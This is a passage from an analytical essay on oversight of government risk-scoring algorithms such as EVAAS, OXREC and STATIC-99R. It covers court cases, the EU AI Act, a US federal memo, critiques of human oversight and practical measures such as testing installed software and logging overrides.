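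The school district in Houston, Texas, used EVAAS, a system from the company SAS, to produce "value-added" scores, which estimate how much a teacher has contributed to pupils' test results. According to Courthouse News, the district introduced the system in 2012 and soon announced that it aimed to dismiss 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS refused to share its algorithms with the teachers or the district.

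Texas teachers facing dismissal have a right to hear the evidence in enough detail to show that the decision is a mistake. The teachers' union argued that nobody could do this with an EVAAS score. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*, federal magistrate judge Smith (2017) described a conflict between the understandable secrecy of commercial algorithms and the constitutional protection against unfair or mistaken decisions. He let the due process claim go forward in May 2017 without ruling that any score was wrong. The teachers did not have to prove an error, because their complaint was that they had no way to check for one.

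Loomis made a similar complaint about secrecy and lost, probably in part because less depended on his score than on the Houston teachers' scores. The Wisconsin court could treat COMPAS as one consideration among several, whereas Houston had announced that it planned to dismiss most of the teachers it rated ineffective.

The parties settled that October. The district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores, set up a panel of teachers and managers to discuss appraisals, and pay 237,000 dollars in legal costs, according to the American Federation of Teachers, the national union. According to a statement republished by the education historian Ravitch (2017) in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*, this ended dismissals based on value-added scores in the district, because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard. The statement comes from the winning side, but it describes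 a practical effect that a ruling on one teacher's score would not have had.

An English case went further in making a public body responsible for checking the software it uses. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), Edward Bridges challenged the force's use of live facial recognition in the Court of Appeal. The software compares faces in a crowd with those on a watchlist and alerts officers when the similarity passes a threshold. English law requires public authorities to consider how their work may affect people of different races and sexes, and Bridges argued that the police had not done so.

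His expert gave evidence that such programs can be biased, but could not comment on this one because the manufacturer would not disclose the details. The Court of Appeal declined to decide whether the software was biased. It held that the police had never tried to find out, either directly or through independent tests. The manufacturer's secrecy might be understandable, but it did not release the police from their own "non-delegable" duty.

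In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) treat *Bridges* as a case about whether the government or the person affected has to test an algorithm and prove that it discriminates. The ruling makes the government responsible for at least the testing, which is sensible because only the agency can demand access to the algorithm before it signs a contract. If the manufacturer refuses, the agency has a legal reason to buy from someone else.

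The duty is about discrimination, though, and many faults are not discriminatory. The Dutch probation organisations never examined whether OXREC's neighbourhood score stood in for ethnicity. A similar duty in the Netherlands would have made them do so, but it might not have made them look for two swapped formulas.

### Getting the score corrected

A court can order an agency to decide again, explain itself or stop, but these orders take a long time to have any effect. CK's right to information about her credit score became final in Austria in October 2019. When she tried to use it, the City of Vienna refused to enforce it, saying Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough, although the company had told her nothing new. She was still waiting when the EU ruling came in February 2025, more than five years later. The Austrian mail-order customer had also waited five years when his case went back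 to the lower court.

By the time a court rules, the score may no longer exist. SCHUFA told the EU court that it had already erased the score OQ was complaining about. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS won its case after five years, but that it had had to delete all the AMAS data and the project was "definitively dead". Such delays hurt agencies too. If AMAS was lawful all along, Austria gave up a system without ever learning whether it helped jobseekers.

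Correcting one person's score may not correct anyone else's. An agency can fix a wrong address in one file without changing the weights used to score everyone. But value-added scores compare teachers with each other, so correcting one teacher's score may slightly change the others. Cases like SyRI and Houston changed more because the claimants were organisations and challenged the system as a whole.

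Litigation also exposes only scores that are too high, because people sue over scores that hurt them. A man rated low instead of medium has no reason to complain. In the Dutch inspectorate's simulation, most of OXREC's errors in general reoffending scores made the risk look too low. Those who might suffer from too low a score, such as a future victim or a child whom nobody visits, do not know about it and usually could not sue if they did.

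In March 2026 the EU Court of Justice gave companies and agencies a little more room to refuse people's requests for their own data. It ruled that such a request can be abusive if its sole purpose is to claim compensation, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access*. This should not affect someone who wants to know why her benefit stopped, but an agency might still try this argument against a claimant whose lawyer has mentioned damages.

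The official who uses the score has almost no part in these challenges, because data protection rights belong to the person the data describe and due process rights belong to the person who stands to lose something. The Houston teachers were public employees, but they could sue because the scores were about them. A probation officer who distrusts OXREC would normally have no such standing, however good her reasons, and would have to raise her concerns with her managers instead.

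The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling could indirectly help the officer. An agency that must tell people which facts counted, and how a different fact would have changed the result, needs to have that information ready for each case. The agency could then also show it on the officer's screen with little extra work.

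## Rules meant to restore control

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties directly on the organisations that make and use risk scores, whereas a court ruling helps officials only indirectly and usually years later. Most of those duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include tools for estimating whether someone will reoffend and deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits. The Act exempts some systems that just prepare a decision, but not if they profile people, so an agency cannot avoid the duties by arguing that its score only ranks cases.

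For crime, the Act goes further and bans systems that predict offences solely by profiling. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid considers OXREC high-risk rather than forbidden, although the tool appears at first sight to fall under this ban. Its reason is that the probation officer's final estimate does not rest on profiling alone. On this reading, the tool is legal only because a person makes the final judgement, even though nobody knows how much the score influences that judgement.

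### Who must do what under the AI Act

The Act divides most duties between two roles. The provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name, while the deployer uses it. A vendor that calculates scores on its own computers and sells the results is normally the provider, and the agency that buys them is the deployer. An agency that builds its own score is both. The Dutch probation organisations are probably both too, since they put Oxford's published formula into their own software. If so, they could not answer a complaint about the software by citing Oxford's validation of the formula.

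A provider must manage the system's risks, check its training data, document how it works, keep automatic logs and make sure it is accurate and robust. It must also tell deployers how accurate the system is, so probation officers would have learned how well OXREC performed in the Dutch test. Because these duties apply to the finished system, they might also have exposed the swapped formulas. But for most listed uses, including reoffending scores, providers assess their own compliance without an outside body, so the organisations that failed to find OXREC's faults for seven years would have certified it themselves.

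Article 14 comes closest to describing effective control. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, which would be hard to reconcile with an Australian-style ban on overriding scores. It is less clear whether officials must see the factors behind each score. A provider could argue that a good manual is enough, though an officer making a decision about a suspect would probably prefer the list of factors.

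The provider must make oversight possible, but the deployer decides whether it happens. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article sets no minimum time per case, so an understaffed agency could formally comply without anyone examining the scores.

Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend use of a system, and tell the provider and the supervisory authority, if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The boards of the probation organisations heard about OXREC's faults in July 2025 and paused it in February 2026. If this duty had applied, they would have found the delay very hard to defend.

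Under Article 25, a company or agency that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information. A provider must also have a written agreement with its component suppliers that sets out the information and technical access it needs. An agency that buys a model and builds it into its own software could therefore have a legal reason to demand the documentation. The Act still protects trade secrets, and it largely exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from the written agreement.

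Article 27 requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong. They must also notify the supervisory authority of the results. Agencies therefore have to consider complaints and internal responsibility before the launch, when the plan is still easy to change. But the assessment only describes a plan, so it doesn't prevent later errors, such as a programmer entering a wrong weight after the agency has approved the plan.

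Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously affects them. The deployer must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR rules at issue in the SCHUFA case, Article 86 does not require the decision to be automated, so an agency cannot avoid it by having an official sign the decision. The official who answers a request for an explanation will need the same information.

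In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. The new wording would let companies automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. Public agencies seldom rely on a contract when they score people, so the proposal matters more to lenders than to benefits offices.

None of these provisions lets the local user correct a score. That remains the provider's task, and the provider learns of an officer's doubts only if her organisation passes them on.

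### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties for listed uses, such as assessing the risk of reoffending or eligibility for benefits, were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed them to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they now apply from August 2028.

Under the original Act, the high-risk duties applied to a system already in use only if its design later changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, had to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The inspectorate therefore said that OXREC must meet most of the requirements by 2030. It wrote this before the Omnibus, so an agency that plans to rely on the 2030 deadline should check it against the amended text.

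This transition rule gives agencies a reason not to improve old scores. The inspectorate recommends retraining OXREC periodically on suitable data, but if retraining counts as a significant change of design, an agency that retrains an old score may have to comply years earlier than one that leaves it alone. The probation organisations could face this choice if they bring back a retrained OXREC after December 2027.

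### Whether OXREC is AI

These duties apply only if the score is an "AI system". The Act defines this as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after it is put into use, and infers from its input how to generate output such as predictions. The probation organisations argued that OXREC is not AI because it does not keep learning. The inspectorate replied that the word "may" makes adaptation optional.

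The inspectorate is right on this point. As Bijlsma and colleagues explain, most machine learning systems learn once from past cases and then stay fixed. A smaller group keeps learning, such as online shops' recommendation systems, which update with every click. If the organisations' argument were accepted, a law on AI would exclude most machine learning.

Whether OXREC "infers" anything is harder to decide, because the word must mean more than turning input into output, which a pocket calculator also does. The inspectorate concludes that OXREC does infer, because a computer worked out its weights from the records of prisoners whose later offences were known. This is supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers.

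But the method it used, Cox regression, dates from the 1970s, when the statistician David Cox developed it to estimate patients' chances of survival. Bijlsma and colleagues point out that in such a method people decide which factors to include and how they combine, and the computer only estimates the weights. A neural network, by contrast, could discover by itself that young suspects with many convictions form a separate risk group. Yet computer scientists readily call some equally simple methods machine learning, including one common in spam filters. Bijlsma and colleagues conclude that a narrower definition than the inspectorate's is defensible, and that the EU Court of Justice will have to decide.

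They are less persuaded by how the inspectorate treats the three scores for sexual offences, which it considers outside the Act because people devised their rules. The exception for rules written by people seems meant for simple software, such as a program that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month, whereas the three scores also rest on statistical research. Officers used one of them, STATIC-99R, about 1,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. It would be odd if the Act protected a man accused of burglary from a badly overseen score but not a man accused of rape.

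A broad definition also has a drawback, because it could cover similar statistics that universities use to predict which students will drop out and doctors use to estimate the risk of heart disease. Bijlsma and colleagues warn that the Act could become a law on statistics, which lawmakers presumably did not intend. However, a narrow definition could leave out scores that affect people's liberty, although the Act names reoffending scores as high-risk. The broad definition seems better because the list of high-risk uses already limits the burden, so many statistical tools would count as AI without having to meet the strictest requirements.

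The Dutch authorities have not settled whether the Act applies to the probation organisations' algorithms. In February 2026, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid wrote that the organisations were still examining the question. The Algorithm Register lists OXREC under "Impactful algorithms". But the chair of the Dutch data protection authority has cited OXREC as an example of an AI system, according to Bijlsma and colleagues. If parliament adopts a draft law making that authority the supervisor for high-risk uses, the organisations may have a supervisor that already considers OXREC an AI system.

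The dispute over how to define AI also has little to do with what went wrong. The swapped formulas and the wrong weight could have occurred in a spreadsheet, and they would have done the same damage whether a computer or a committee had chosen the original weights. A rule requiring every agency to test the software behind any score that affects a person's liberty or income would not need to define AI.

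### Duties that already applied

Even before the AI Act, the GDPR required the probation organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment for profiling of this kind. They had assessed the whole process of writing advice, but the inspectorate found that the document did not mention algorithms. They have since commissioned a data protection impact assessment for OXREC. This is a discouraging precedent for Article 27 of the AI Act, because it shows that an agency can complete an impact assessment and still overlook the tool that most needs one.

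The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights publishes a framework for judging whether a risk profile discriminates under Dutch equality law. The framework treats neighbourhood and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. An agency may use them as inputs only if it shows that they substantially improve the score, that no reasonable alternative exists and that the benefits outweigh the harm. The agency must also monitor quality continuously.

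The probation service had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it had "minimal impact", changing a prediction by 0 to 2% on average. But if the score barely changes the prediction, it probably doesn't make OXREC substantially better, and under this framework the service has no good reason to use it. The inspectorate concluded that OXREC's use of the two inputs was prohibited as things stood. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid was more cautious. It wrote that the inputs might lead to indirect discrimination and that the organisations would investigate whether this was justified.

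The Dutch data protection authority had also advised that an official expected to intervene must know how an automated selection works and how it affects the final decision. The inspectorate found that officers did not get enough explanation to recognise the people for whom OXREC was less reliable.

Several rules against what happened were already in force, but for years nobody enforced them. The inspectorate's investigation of the probation service was its first into algorithms. More inspections under the existing rules might help officials sooner than new duties that begin in December 2027.

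### The American memo on high-impact AI

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. Federal agencies follow a memo that the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's office, issued in April 2025. The memo covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for these systems. They must test a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal.

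An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet these requirements, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. This resembles the duty to suspend in Article 26, but it applies even if nobody has found a fault, so an agency that has never tested its score is already in breach.

The memo binds only federal agencies, so it does not apply to the scores California uses in its prisons, Michigan's unemployment system or the child protection tools in Pennsylvania and Colorado. It is also an internal government instruction rather than a law, and a later administration can replace it, as the current administration did with a memo issued under President Biden.

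Within the federal government, whether a system counts as high-impact depends largely on whether its output is a "principal basis" for a decision. A system can meet this test even when a person makes the final decision, so the memo avoids the weakness of Article 22. But each agency judges its own systems. It may describe a score as "support", only one consideration among several, and conclude that it has nothing high-impact to report.

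Federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI systems, which should allow outsiders to question such judgements. An inventory is only as reliable as the agency's answers, as California's first count showed. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, conclude that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, have not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. An official can learn from a published list that her agency considers a score low-impact, but not how the score was reached. An outsider learns even less if the entry is missing or incomplete.

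### Green's objection to human oversight

Both the AI Act and the American memo rely partly on a person who checks the score. Ben Green considers this a mistake. He collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. They are 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of American tool, including Allegheny County's child protection score. Some policies merely restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Others stress officials' discretion, and the strictest demand "meaningful" human involvement.

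Green argues that nearly all the research shows people cannot reliably do the checking these policies expect of them. He concludes that requiring oversight can do more harm than good. The requirement reassures legislators and the public, so agencies can adopt tools that would otherwise meet resistance. When such a tool fails, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

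The Dutch case closely fits the second part of this argument. OXREC falls outside the Act's list of banned systems because officers exercise their own judgement, and the organisations defended the tool mainly on that ground. Yet officers could not see the tool's weights.

Green's claim about people's abilities is harder to accept without qualification. Hotline staff in Allegheny County sent many families for investigation even though their scores were wrongly low. In the Colorado trial, families seem to have done better when teams could see a score, although the teams often did not follow it. Officials in both places had their own information, and the Colorado teams also discussed cases as a group. A policy that gives officials both information of their own and a group discussion may work better than the policies Green surveyed.

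But none of the Allegheny staff's good decisions exposed the software fault. The field evidence therefore supports using officials to judge individual cases, but Green is right on the matter of software errors, since the evidence gives agencies no reason to rely on officials to find them.

Green would keep both algorithms and human oversight, but would require an agency to first justify in writing why a score belongs in a high-stakes decision. The agency should not use a score that violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the decision or cannot be trusted, even if a person oversees it. It would also have to produce evidence that the planned oversight works and that officials decide better with the score than without it. The public would have to be able to review the justification, and the agency could use the score only after approval.

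Green's proposal would usefully shift the burden of proof. At present an official or a claimant has to show that a score is harmful. Under the proposal, the Polish labour ministry would have had to show in advance that clerks who had little time and feared their supervisors would correct the computer's mistakes, and it could hardly have done so.

The proposal demands evidence that sometimes exists only after an agency has used the score. The Colorado trial, for example, could measure the score's benefits only by letting some teams use it. A strict rule would have prevented that trial, so the rule should exempt limited experiments that have an independent evaluator.

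Approval also comes too early to catch many faults. In 2018 the Dutch probation organisations could have submitted a respectable justification, with a Dutch validation study and a policy that let officers depart from the score. Reviewers might have asked for evidence that the officers' oversight worked, but they would have had no reason to look for the swapped formulas, which were in the software, not the application. Public approval can be superficial too, as when the Dutch parliament passed the SyRI law without meaningful debate.

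### What an agency can do itself

Most of the practical measures that would help an agency's officials do not require a new law, but few have been evaluated.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Independent test of installed software | The software differs from the formula | It exposed all three OXREC faults, but there is no known comparison across agencies |
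| Displayed factors | Officials cannot spot a wrong or missing fact | Laboratory experiments with mixed results |
| Logged overrides | An error affects one group of people | No known evaluation |
| Named owner with power to suspend | A known fault stays in use | No known evaluation |
| Route for staff to report errors | Doubts stay in individual files | No known evaluation |
| Access and audit rights in contracts | The agency cannot examine a vendor's model | No known evaluation |

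**Testing the software.** A test of the installed software is the best place to start because it is cheap and its result is clear. Suppose a score has 13 questions with three possible answers each. There are 3^13, or about 1.6 million, combinations of answers, which sounds like a great deal to check. But if the formula simply adds up a weight for each answer, the tester can begin with one invented person and change one answer at a time:

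number of invented people = 1 + 13 × (3 − 1) = 27

If the software gives the right result for all 27, every weight is correct. Testing a model whose factors affect each other would require more invented people, since some errors appear only with certain combinations of factors.

The tester should not be the person who wrote the software, because that person might repeat the same misunderstanding. Someone also has to run the test again after every change. Two of OXREC's faults cancelled out for short detentions, so in 2018 the software would have used the right formula for an invented person with a three-month detention. If a programmer had then corrected only the swap, it would have used the wrong one. The inspectorate recommends checking the software after changes.

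Such a test shows only that the software matches the formula. The formula may still be a poor fit for the people it scores. Two of the three sexual-offence scores, for example, have apparently never been validated on a Dutch population. Researchers did test STATIC-99R on Dutch men, using data from 1995 to 2002, and it ranked them by risk reasonably well. But they did not check whether the men it rated high risk reoffended as often as that category implies. An agency needs to repeat both the software test and the validation, and validation takes much longer because the agency has to wait for outcomes.

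**Showing officials more.** OXREC gives Dutch officers a percentage but no weights, while the three sexual-offence scores give them points but no percentage. This matters because the tools define their risk categories differently, so a 25% chance of reoffending is high on STATIC-99R but low on OXREC. According to the inspectorate, "high" begins at 19.6% on STATIC-99R and at 50% for general reoffending on OXREC.

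There may be good reasons for this, since a new sexual offence is more serious than a shoplifting charge. But an officer who does not know about it could easily conclude that a man rated "high" on STATIC-99R will probably reoffend. Adding the percentage to one screen and the main factors to the other should be simple. The experiments on explanations suggest that officials may not catch more errors as a result, so an agency could introduce the new screen in half of its offices and compare them with the rest.

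**Logging overrides.** A record of overrides can reveal a fault much sooner than records of reoffending can. Take 4,000 reports, half of them about people who have served long sentences. Officers depart from the score in 24% of those cases and in 20% of the others. The usual margin of chance for such a difference is:

standard error = √(0.24 × 0.76 / 2,000 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 2,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

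The four-point difference is about three times as large, so chance is unlikely to explain it. At the rate Dutch officers used OXREC, collecting 4,000 reports would take about five weeks, but the score predicts what people will do over two years.

The gap would show the agency where to look, but it would not prove that the score was wrong, because officers might know more about people who have spent years in prison. The agency could then test the software the same day by running an invented long-term prisoner through it. The method fails if officials follow the score regardless of their own judgment, because the log would then contain too few overrides to be informative.

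The software can log the score and the official's final judgement automatically. The Dutch organisations must already have had both, since they could tell the inspectors that the two agreed in 78% of cases. Logging does not require officials to type a justification, a requirement that may discourage them from departing from the score at all.

**Giving someone the power to stop a tool.** A tool can stay in use after someone finds faults in it, as happened with OXREC, which had no single owner. When the inspectors reported the faults, the organisations told them that stopping OXREC would seriously disrupt their work. The inspectorate wrote that it would be "logical" to pause the tool if the organisations could not repair it quickly, but did not include this in its numbered recommendations. Before they paused OXREC, the organisations also had to coordinate with the prosecution service, the courts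 and the prison service.

A named owner could have acted faster, but only with a substitute ready. The substitute turned out to be fairly simple, since officers could keep using their existing questionnaire. If the organisations had written down this plan in 2018 and agreed it with the courts, they could have switched OXREC off within days. An agency could also decide in advance which faults require a pause, so that the owner does not have to argue for one while the score is still in use.

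**Letting staff report errors.** The owner should also receive reports from the people who use the score. Allegheny's staff noticed that individual scores looked wrong, dealt with the family and moved on to the next call. If there were 10,000 doubtful cases a year and staff had sent a short message about just one in 500, the owner would have received 20 messages. Several messages about the same kind of family would have been a good reason to examine the software.

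The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. An officer who thinks a risk score of 12 looks too low has no breach to report, and she should not have to become a whistleblower to question the score. A button beside the score for reporting doubts would be enough, provided someone answers the reports. Staff will probably stop using it if they never hear what happened to their reports.

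When a vendor runs the risk score, the agency needs a contractual right to test and monitor it. The most useful clauses would let the agency test the live system with profiles of invented people, require notice before the vendor changes a weight, and require the vendor to supply the main factors behind each score. A general right to audit the vendor's data security does not cover any of this.

The agency can run the software test without seeing the code if the vendor supplies the correct results for the invented people. A vendor that keeps its formula secret may refuse, with some reason, because 27 well-chosen results are enough to work out every weight in a simple additive score. The vendor could instead let an independent tester run the test in confidence. If it refuses that too, nobody outside the company can check the score, and the agency should find another supplier before its officials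 have to use the score.
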